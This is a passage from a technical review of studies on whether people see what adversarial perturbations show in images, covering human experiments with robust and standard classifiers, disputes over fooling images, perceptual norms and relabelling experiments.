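For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and no time limit. They showed two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions plainly showed the original object, so only the difference between the perturbations could systematically guide the answer. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, and the perturbations came from six standard networks. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in the pair of images:

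- The first compared a photograph of a cat, say, perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks with the same photograph perturbed to look less like one. The question is natural, but people might simply prefer a sharper picture to a blurrier one.
- The second compared a perturbation towards a new class with the same perturbation mirrored from left to right. The unmirrored version looked more distorted, although a follow-up experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
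- The third compared perturbations towards two different new classes, such as cat and truck. In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like image, and in others the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the stranger image. The drawback is that it makes little sense to ask which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

People chose the version that the networks favoured about 53% to 55% of the time in the first experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two. Guessing would give 50%. The preference grew with the perturbation budget, but it was detectable even at 2 levels, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2. In the third experiment, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time at that budget, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations.

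People and networks are therefore biased in the same direction, but by very different amounts. An excess of two answers in a hundred would be undetectable in any one person, and it shows up here only because hundreds of people each made 96 choices. Participants also made relatively few errors when classifying single images perturbed by 16 levels, so the perturbations had not changed what the pictures showed. Like the aeroplane condition, these experiments test a bias between two options.

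In another comparison, at 16 levels, 396 people chose between perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and from self-attention networks, which can relate distant patches directly. They preferred the self-attention version roughly 60% to 63% of the time. Its perturbations had more edges, many of which followed edges in the photograph. People tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength explains very little of the individual choices. Those edges can include the outline of an object part, such as an ear, but the measure counts edges over the whole image and does not distinguish the edges of object parts from other edges.

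The simulated retina mattered less than Elsayed and colleagues had suspected. Veerabadran and colleagues kept it but found no reliably strong benefit from adding it.

### Perturbations that make people report another animal

Nearly all the networks in both studies were standard. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared standard and robust networks directly, and found that perturbations made using robust networks had a much larger effect on people. It used the same nine animal classes as Tsipras and colleagues, who had judged by eye that people could often mistake images perturbed using robust networks for another class.

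The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no pattern after it, and participants then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The perturbations came from ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their adversarial training, with ℓ2 training budgets of 0 (the standard network), 1, 3 and 10. The budgets for the test images ranged from 0.1 to 50. Most of the analysis concerns budgets up to 30, because random perturbations of that size don't stop people from recognising the object. A perturbation of 30 spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image changes each value by about 20 levels.

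At a budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to give a label other than the original about 90% of the time. Those from the standard network had very little effect. With targeted perturbations from the network trained at 3, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Perturbations from the standard network had no targeted effect. Gaziv and colleagues corrected these figures for careless answers, whose rate they estimated by mixing in trials that showed a plain blue circle or triangle.

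Blending a real photograph of the target animal into the image, within the same budget, left people's answers at the baseline. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of that distance and leaves the second animal only faintly visible. For a change of the same size, following the robust network's gradient is far more effective at making people answer "dog" than blending in a photograph of a dog.

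Perturbations from the network adversarially trained at 3 influenced people more than those from the network trained at 1, but training at 10 brought no further gain and made the untargeted perturbations somewhat less effective. Misleading people took about twice the perturbation that caused the same error rate in a separately trained copy of the robust network. The effect changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a rushed glance.

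This is much closer to recognising a class than the earlier experiments, because people chose among nine animals, including the one in the original photograph. But even a nine-way choice can make an image seem clearer than it is. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, more often than with photographs, although the researchers note that the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some classes. Noise doesn't already show another animal that people could choose instead, so a weak resemblance to the target is enough to make it the best of the nine labels.

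The experiment also doesn't show which features people used to recognise the animal. They may have relied on colour, since a red patch may suggest a crab and blue water a fish. In one variant, the perturbation targeted two classes at once, such as frog and bird, and people's answers were often divided between them. To the researchers, the features of both animals seemed to merge into one figure. Such images would be useful for testing whether people can locate a part such as the beak, but participants only chose a class.

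### The dispute over fooling images

Zhou and Firestone (2019) concluded in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can make sense of even stranger-looking images. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and did not limit them to brief exposures. Half of the experiments used the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet, such as the "baseball" with red stitching. Participants usually had to guess which label a machine had given the picture. In every experiment, a large majority did better than chance.

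Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person agreed with the network. The table shows both measures.

| Images and task | Number of options | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images, network's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
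| Same images, network's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same images, guess the network's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images, find the one that fits a label | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
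| Computer-rendered objects with a perturbed surface | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most with 48 options. Guessing gives one match in 48 on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would pass this test by guessing at random. Of the 335 people who took the two experiments with 48 options, none agreed with the network on even half the images.

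Zhou and Firestone were still right that people and the network have something in common. Agreement of 10% is about five times what guessing would produce, and the network's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the images. But for roughly three quarters of the images, people's most popular choice was a different label. An image may well suggest the network's label without being a recognisable picture of the object.

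### How wrong answers and image selection change the score

Dujmović and colleagues then showed people ten of the patterned images, each with the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, 100 people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. For another 100 people, the researchers picked alternatives that shared visible features with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano could also be labelled a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement with the network in this group was 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing.

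Choosing difficult alternatives by hand lowers the score, just as choosing them at random raises it, so neither figure is the true level of agreement. The lower one is still informative, because hardly anyone would call a photograph of a real volcano a table lamp, however difficult the alternatives. People evidently saw the orange curve in the perturbed image and could use it to rule out many labels, but not to work out which of the remaining ones was right.

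The choice of image mattered even more. Nguyen and colleagues produced several fooling images for each class. In a preliminary study, 100 people picked the image most like its class and the one least like it. A new group matched the "most like" images to the network's labels well above chance, while another group scored below chance on the "least like" ones. The network's confidence was equally high for both sets, so it is a poor guide to which images people will recognise.

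How people respond to images that look like static seems to depend on how the images were made. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement for eight evolved images, although they noticed that these often had a small object-like blob near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues instead started from random pixels and followed the gradient of AlexNet or ResNet-18 until the network was more than 99% confident. People saw three of these images alongside photographs of the target class and had to pick the image that matched. They did no better than chance, and no single image scored significantly above it. These results support what researchers had reported from looking at such images themselves.

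Agreement among networks did not help much either. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 patterned images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People again did well when the alternatives were random, but scored slightly below chance when the alternatives shared features. The selection of images may have contributed to this, because a researcher had first removed any image that looked like a real example of its class, and people would have agreed with the networks most on those images.

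Of these images, the photographs with a perturbed corner are the closest to a large perturbation of an ordinary picture. The LaVAN attack changes only about 2% of the pixels, but strongly enough to be obvious, and its creators had noticed that the patch sometimes resembles a miniature of the target. People preferred the target label to a random one for all 22 images. However, they saw five photographs of each option beside the image, so they could match colours and textures without identifying an object.

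### From a list of labels to free naming

If people either recognised an image or guessed evenly among the options, the share they recognised would be

(a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from guessing. This share should stay roughly the same when the list gets longer. For the patterned fooling images, it is 48% with two options but only 8% with 48. With four options and ten of the same images, it is 33% when the wrong labels are random and 5% when they share the image's features. The formula is crude, because people can also rule out some options and guess among the rest. But this seems to be just what they did, since real recognition would not disappear when someone adds "table lamp" to the list.

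Other results look stronger by the same calculation. The share is about 55% for the targeted perturbations from robust networks, where people had nine options, and about 80% for the averaged perturbations in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, where people picked the right one of 20 labels 80.7% of the time. But the classes on those lists were quite different from one another, so using more similar classes might lower these figures too.

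Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably could not identify the target classes of their images without some idea of the options, but they answer that a network also has to choose from a fixed set of labels. They add that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction that people can make and a classifier cannot express. These are fair reasons to compare people and networks on the same task, but they leave open whether someone who wasn't given the options would see a dog in the picture.

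Participants in their "What is this?" experiment chose from 48 labels rather than naming the images freely. The closest to free naming was a small preliminary study by Dujmović and colleagues, in which 20 people made up three labels for each image. The researchers used these answers to find tempting wrong options for the main experiment, not to measure how often people came up with the network's label.

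Using handwritten digits avoids much of the problem, because ten options cover every digit. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, asked "What number is this image?" about nearly 20,000 generated images, and kept the answers of 246 people. They made the images by using classifiers to steer a diffusion model towards images between two digits, such as 3 and 7. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The diffusion model helped a lot, because it had learned what handwriting looks like. The researchers added it because images of this kind are often hard for people to recognise without such a prior.

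The classifiers were much worse at predicting how divided people would be. For VGG, the correlation between the network's uncertainty and the variety of people's answers was 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 only after the researchers trained the network on human answers. In a follow-up with 18 people in a laboratory, they trained a separate network for each person and used these networks to make images intended to be read differently by two people. When a pair did give the two intended digits, each person was about 12 percentage points more likely to give the digit intended for them than with the original images. These experiments tested recognition of whole digits, and the researchers did not ask people which stroke made a 3 look like a 7.

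### When robust networks and people disagree

The results of Gaziv and colleagues might suggest that a robust network classifies images roughly as people do, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* looks for exceptions. The researchers searched for images that one of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to one class, such as golden retriever, and another to a different class, such as lion. They searched only images that a GAN can produce, so the results contained object-like forms instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for these 1,008 images, without a time limit, and said how certain they were.

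Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it. The average over the four had to be 50%, because the two classifiers targeted by each image always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier usually agreed with people and its rivals usually didn't. In a simulation where people's answers followed one of the classifiers, that classifier agreed with them about 86% of the time. No classifier came close to this in the experiment, even on images where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

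The tests on other classifiers are easier to interpret, because nobody had chosen the images to mislead them. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted attacks agreed with participants no more often than the rest.

The newer study's result is compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues, who perturbed ordinary photographs and measured how often people agreed with a robust network. The newer study deliberately selected images on which two robust networks disagreed. A robust network can usually be used to find a change that makes people answer "dog", even if it also classifies some images with high confidence as something other than what people see. The newer study's images come from a GAN, which may have added features that neither classifier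 needed. For the question of parts, the main limitation is again that participants chose between two whole classes.

### Nobody has asked about the ears

Participants in these experiments were not asked to mark or name a part of an object in a perturbed image. In some other recent surveys, such as the one in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people judged only whether an image looked altered. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected ratings of how noticeable the alterations in adversarial images were, and found little relation between these ratings and how many other networks an image fooled.

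*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to studying object parts. The researchers used ClickMe, a set of maps in which people highlighted the regions of ordinary photographs that matter for recognising the object. People mostly highlighted an animal's face, a car's front and wheels, or an aeroplane's cockpit and wings. For each of 283 networks, the researchers computed small ℓ2 perturbations of 1,000 photographs and measured how well each perturbation's location matched the map for that photograph.

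The match between the perturbations and the human maps generally worsened as ImageNet accuracy rose. The rank correlation was 0.38 for one moderately accurate network and −0.15 for one of the most accurate. Perturbations for adversarially trained networks matched the maps moderately well but still changed the surroundings at least as much as the object. The best match came from networks that Linsley and colleagues had trained to make their gradients resemble the human maps. One such perturbation distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture alone. This result is partly to be expected, because the training had pushed the gradient towards the face and the perturbation follows the gradient.

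These maps show where people look for evidence in a clean photograph. The people who made them never saw the perturbations, so a high correlation shows that a perturbation fell on the monkey's face, but not that it contained anything like an eye. The perturbations were also the smallest that could change the network's answer, so they may look quite different from large ones.

Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether people see object parts in perturbed images. They could use a robust network to perturb photographs of fish and crabs, which have no visible ears, towards "dog". Participants who did not know the target would outline and name any body parts they saw, without a list of options. Perturbations of the same size towards "insect" would show how often people report ears when the target has no visible ears either. The overlap between participants' outlines would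 show whether they saw ears in the same place. Some participants should see only small cut-outs of the image, because people who have already decided that the image shows a dog will expect ears.

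## How the meaning of a perturbation changes with its size

For a linear classifier, the best perturbation looks the same at every size. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x = Σwᵢxᵢ, with fixed weights wᵢ, so adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the photograph shows. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value raises the score most when it moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The best perturbation is therefore ε · sign(w), which raises the score by εΣ|wᵢ|. Under an ℓ2 budget, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ, so it is largest when δ has length ε and points the same way as w. The best perturbation is then εw/‖w‖₂, which raises the score by ε‖w‖₂.

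In both formulas, ε only multiplies a fixed pattern. Increasing ε raises the pattern's contrast but cannot add an ear shape that isn't already in the weights.

The first formula also shows how an invisible change can have a large effect. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, changing one pixel value over its whole range moves the score by about 0.001. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 8 levels out of 255, each in the right direction, moves it by 4.7.

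Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave much like linear models. As evidence, they showed that a single step along the sign of the gradient is often enough to cause a misclassification. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. If the linear account held at every size, a large perturbation would look just like a small one with higher contrast.

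### Changing gradients and clipped pixels

Many deep networks are exactly linear only within small regions of image space. Their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, so the slopes stay constant until some unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed exactly where this happens along a straight line between two images. Lines in an adversarial direction crossed more of these regions than lines in random directions, which contradicts a basic assumption of the linear account. However, the number of crossings doesn't measure how much the slopes change at each one, so a network can still be close enough to linear over a few levels for a one-step attack to work.

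A small example shows how the pattern can change. Suppose a score depends on the strength a of some speckle and the strength b of an ear-shaped edge:

a + 0.5b + 4 · max(0, b − 0.1).

When a and b are both zero, the score has a slope of 1 in a and 0.5 in b. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, small gradient steps end at a = 0.18 and b = 0.09, so the perturbation is mostly speckle. Once b passes 0.1, the slope in b jumps to 4.5. Under a budget of 1, PGD recomputes the gradient after that point and ends at a = 0.22 and b = 0.98, which is nearly all edge, with a score of 4.2. Multiplying the small perturbation by five would give a = 0.89 and b = 0.45, with a score of only 2.5.

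A real network may not contain anything like the last term. The large perturbations of standard networks still look like noise, so curvature allows the content to change but doesn't guarantee it.

Clipping can change the pattern even for a linear classifier. A pixel value of 240 can rise by only 15 levels, which doesn't matter under a budget of 8 but removes more than half of the change under a budget of 32. If the budget covers the whole range, the best adversarial image sets every value to 0 or 255, depending on the sign of its weight. The perturbation is that image minus the photograph, so it contains a negative of the photograph. Menn and colleagues avoided this kind of effect by not clipping.

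### Four cases, from an invisible change to another class

When a perturbation is too small to see, the original label is still correct, so a different answer from the network is a mistake. The mistake shows that the network is sensitive to some pattern near that image. When magnified for display, the pattern mostly reflects the network's gradients there, so it is little help in predicting what else the network would label as, say, a cat.

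When the perturbation is visible but the object is still clear, a changed classification is also a mistake. This mistake is more informative because the added pattern has outweighed an intact object. It is good evidence of which patterns strongly affect the network, although some of the shape may still come from the photograph.

A perturbed image is ambiguous when neither the original label nor the new one is clearly wrong. For example, a frog may look enough like a deer that some people would say "frog", others "deer", and others would refuse to choose. Such images help identify features that affect both people and the network, because a perturbation computed only to change the network's answer has also changed some people's.

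Finally, the image may show another class. If a frog has become a deer, "deer" is the correct answer, although a benchmark that uses the original label counts it as an error. A perturbation this large shows little about how sensitive the network is near the original photograph, much of which may be gone, but it does show one pattern that is enough for the network to answer "deer". Other patterns may work equally well, including the noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled from standard networks.

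Perturbations don't always pass through all four cases as they grow. With a standard network, the frog may disappear under noise without ever resembling a deer. We can't tell from the budget alone which case an image belongs to, because in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, perturbations with the same budget affected people very differently depending on the network.

### Perturbations that change a person's answer

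*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) divides the images within a perturbation budget by the label a person would give them, called the Oracle label. Images that keep the original photograph's label are Oracle-invariant, and the rest are Oracle-sensitive. This division depends on the photograph and the budget, not on any network's prediction.

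On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 are treated as imperceptible. At 16/255, some perturbed pictures look unchanged and others look partly like another class. At 32/255, the change is clearly visible and often alters the Oracle label, which is the class a person would assign. These boundaries come from inspecting example pictures, not from an experiment in which people labelled the pictures.

The boundaries also vary between images and datasets. In Addepalli and colleagues' examples, high-contrast images keep their class even under large budgets, while low-contrast ones lose it under smaller ones. Presumably a faint outline is easier to cover or redraw than a strong one. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, they put the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 figure.

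Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to keep the original label for every image within the perturbation budget, even when the perturbation makes a frog look partly like a deer. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of a PGD-trained network on clean images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, while its accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 rose from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, another common training method, the larger budget reduced both accuracies.

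Their own method uses ordinary adversarial training until the budget reaches three quarters of its final size. After that, it alternates between two kinds of perturbed image:

- For the first kind, PGD raises the loss as usual, but the network no longer has to answer "frog" with full confidence. The training target is a blend of its own answers to the clean image and to an image perturbed at least as strongly, so it may partly answer "deer".
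- For the second kind, the attack must also keep the image close to the original according to LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations of a network instead of pixels. The target is the network's answer to the clean image.

Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS could separate Oracle-invariant from Oracle-sensitive images when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used a standard network, as it usually does.

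They compared their method with the strongest earlier one that used no extra training data. On a large network, accuracy at 16/255 was 35.3%, up from 30.9% with the earlier method, and clean accuracy was about 85% with both. They measured accuracy at 16/255 with two gradient-free attacks because these leave the object recognisable. The improvement was greater on high-contrast images, where a large perturbation seldom changes the class. This suggests that the division is real, even though the method uses the network's prediction in place of a person's judgement.

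### Errors that people also make

Perturbations within the usual budget of 8/255 also change the class of some images. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues used their most robust CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled these perturbed images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the clean versions.

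Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images (about 284), most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The researchers call these images deceptive and say they clearly depict the wrong class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

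Most of the network's errors were therefore real mistakes about a recognisable object, but in about 11% of them the network agreed with most of the people. These figures are approximate because the people were three researchers who knew that the pictures had fooled a network, which makes them atypical viewers, and because some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to recognise even when clean. But their accuracy was about 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, so the perturbations must have caused most of the difficulty.

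Addepalli and colleagues may have judged 8/255 imperceptible because they attacked far less robust networks. Perturbations of robust networks tend to contain more features that people recognise, so as networks become more robust, a smaller budget is probably enough to make a picture look like a different class to people.

This limits how high the usual measure of robustness can go. If people correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the performance of networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of synthetic data. From these curves, they predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. The two estimates agree well, but some of that may be luck, because the curves are extrapolated a long way and the human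 figure depends on perturbations designed for one network. Perturbations designed for a better network might more often change what people see.

Actual networks are still well below this ceiling. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the network in this study has the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 73.71%. The network that Mądry and colleagues published with their PGD training method scores 44.04%, and a standard network scores 0%. The record dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same network in first place, and according to *VanillaBench* (2026), all 98 robust models on this leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

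Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the best network's score on CIFAR-10 from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. Changed labels therefore explain only part of the gap between networks and people. The network's remaining errors are on objects that people can recognise.

### Changes that people see and the network ignores

A perturbation can also change an image's correct label without changing the network's prediction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call the resulting image an invariance adversarial example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network that is too insensitive to such changes still classifies it as a 3.

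They made such images from MNIST digits without using any network's gradient:

1. Take a test digit and look for a training image of a different digit that is as close to it as possible, allowing small rotations and shifts.
2. Subtract one image from the other to get a perturbation.
3. If the budget limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm), group these pixels into clusters and keep only the clusters needed to change the digit. If it limits the change per value, move each value towards the other digit as far as the budget allows.

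Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers were the same label and that label differed from the original. The table shows how often this happened, and how often networks gave the same label as people on the digits that people now read differently. The ℓ∞ budgets are fractions of the full pixel range.

| Budget | Digits people relabelled | Agreement with people, standard network | Agreement with people, five robust networks |
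|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, typically 25 pixels | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

The standard network agreed with people more often than any of the robust ones. The percentages come from fairly few digits, and some of the robust networks had not been designed for changes of this kind or size. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, and the larger the perturbations used in training, the less often the network agreed with people on the new digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that more robust networks agreed with people less often on such digits.

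The clearest case is a network proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per value. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. People read 88% of these as a new digit, which makes the answer guaranteed by the proof wrong even though the proof is correct. The network agreed with people on 12% of the 50.

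A network can learn to ignore such changes because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits, few of which are halfway between two classes. This makes some simple features both predictive and very hard to disturb. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and a change of 0.4 per value doesn't remove that signal. So a robust feature may not be one that people use. Shifting and rotating the digits during training improved agreement with people, but the networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the standard one.

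The stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 is thus an example of a nameable part that people rely on but that may not affect a network's output.

Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem with photographs once networks become robust to larger changes. They cite earlier work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Some CIFAR-10 networks have been trained to ignore changes of up to 32/255, but the pictures from Tsipras and colleagues can show a different class at that size, so a network should sometimes change its answer.

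### Equal norms, unequal visibility

No single budget separates the four cases because the usual norms ignore where a change falls and what shape it has.

In the example from Tramèr and colleagues, two perturbations of a goldfinch photograph both have an ℓ2 norm of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple. The other is random noise, which changes each value by about 12 levels if the picture has 224×224 pixels. The pineapple can fit within that norm because it covers only part of the picture. For example, changes averaging 30% of the pixel range could fill a square of about 37×37 pixels, which is less than 3% of the picture.

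The ℓ∞ norm has a different weakness. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls it a reasonable but arbitrary choice. It was used because digital devices don't register very small changes to a value, but people also notice how many pixels change, which the norm doesn't measure.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm in this family matches what people notice. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference. They could go back to the original at any time. The analysis covers the 42 people who passed all the attention checks.

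The most informative comparison used two perturbations of the cat, each altering 288 red values by the same amount. One changed values scattered at random, and the other changed values around the cat's eyes. At equal strength, the two have the same p-norm for every p, because the p-norm of s values that each change by a is a·s^(1/p). If any p-norm matched perception, people would notice both perturbations at the same strength. The median strength at which they noticed them was 62 levels for the scattered values and 37 for those around the eyes, so no p-norm matches perception.

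Other comparisons show how far off the common norms can be:

- On the cat, people noticed a change to a central rectangle of 8×12 pixels at 35 levels, but needed only 12 levels when the square measured 101×101 pixels. The ℓ∞ norms differ by a factor of almost three.
- On the macaw, people noticed a PGD perturbation at an ℓ2 norm equivalent to about 2 levels per value. When the perturbation instead brightened all the dark values and darkened all the bright ones, they needed the equivalent of 8 or 9 levels.

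Sen and colleagues also tried several other measures, including structural similarity (which compares local brightness and contrast) and a distance based on a deep network. None matched people's judgements, although the 3-norm came closest.

Norms also fail to predict whether people will see a different object, which is a separate question from whether they notice a change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Different groups saw the originals, ordinary adversarial versions, or versions designed to mislead people as well. When the researchers altered about 4% of the pixels in a digit to mislead people, only 3% of the answers were correct. Two pictures can also look nearly the same despite a large ℓ2 distance between them. Slightly rotating and shifting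 a 32×32 photograph of a dog or a horse gave ℓ2 distances of at least 15.8, where the largest possible distance is 55.4.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) makes a similar point with MNIST, where digits of different classes can be closer together under several norms than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. For example, one 7 and one 9 are 3.2 apart in ℓ2 distance. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3, up or down at random, would usually leave it readable but put it 8.4 from the original.

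A better distance formula might reduce these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If a formula always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Until such a formula exists, people have to look at each perturbed image of a frog to decide whether it still shows a frog.

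## Tests of whether the classifier uses what the perturbation shows

When a perturbation containing an ear changes the label from "cat" to "dog", the ear may or may not have caused the change. Researchers can test this by adding the ear alone to the clean photograph or by deleting it from the full perturbation, but the two tests can give different results. If the ear and some background speckle can each produce "dog" on their own, adding the ear changes the label, but deleting it has no effect because the speckle is still there. If the network needs both, deleting the ear restores "cat", but adding it alone doesn't change the label.

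The contour test by Menn and colleagues was an addition test for whole objects. The experiments below intervene on whole perturbations, movable patches or regions of photographs. None isolates an object part, such as an ear, that a perturbation has created.

### Training a new network on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations of standard networks contain anything that is also present in ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the experiment ran as follows:

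1. Train a standard network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Use targeted PGD to perturb the image towards that class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly, this is about 2 levels out of 255 per value.
4. Replace the correct label with the wrong class.
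5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, then test it on clean test images with their correct labels.

Under the fixed rule, pictures of birds get the label "cat" and pictures of cats get the label "deer". To a person, every label in the training set is wrong. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should learn to call birds "cat" and score close to zero on the test.

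| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the faint pattern that PGD added to the birds must have something in common with real photographs of cats. The first network also responds to this pattern, since PGD found it by following that network's gradient.

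The new network could also have learned from the visible birds. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues checked how often it gave the shifted label on clean test images, such as "cat" for a bird. It gave the shifted label 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time, so it had learned more from the faint pattern than from the visible object. When they computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the new network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct label 5.8% of the time. A perturbation this small seldom changes a robust network's answer, so it contains little of the target class for a new network to learn.

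The experiment does not cover the large, recognisable perturbations computed against robust networks. Results for those perturbations would be hard to interpret, because "cat" is a reasonable label for a bird image that PGD has changed to look like a cat.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from a random training image and changed it until its representation in a chosen network matched that of another image, such as a cat photograph. They labelled the result "cat" and trained a new network on a whole dataset of such images. When the chosen network was standard, the images mostly still looked like the pictures they had started from, yet the new network reached 87.7% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 85.4% when the chosen network was robust. The new network therefore learned about as much from images that didn't resemble their labels as from images that did.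 However, the network trained on the robust version was harder to fool. It kept 48.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained in the ordinary way on the original photographs.

This is strong evidence that networks can classify using patterns that people do not see, but weaker evidence that people could not recognise those patterns under any conditions, because even a perfectly drawn whisker would be invisible at 2 levels per value. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is less acute, or because they cannot grasp fine detail spread across a whole image. The relabelling experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the patterns are just too faint. Magnified perturbations of standard networks do usually look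 like noise, but that is separate evidence.

### Could faint ears explain the result?

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiment in August 2019, and the researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Two of the comments, both by Gabriel Goh, directly concern object parts.

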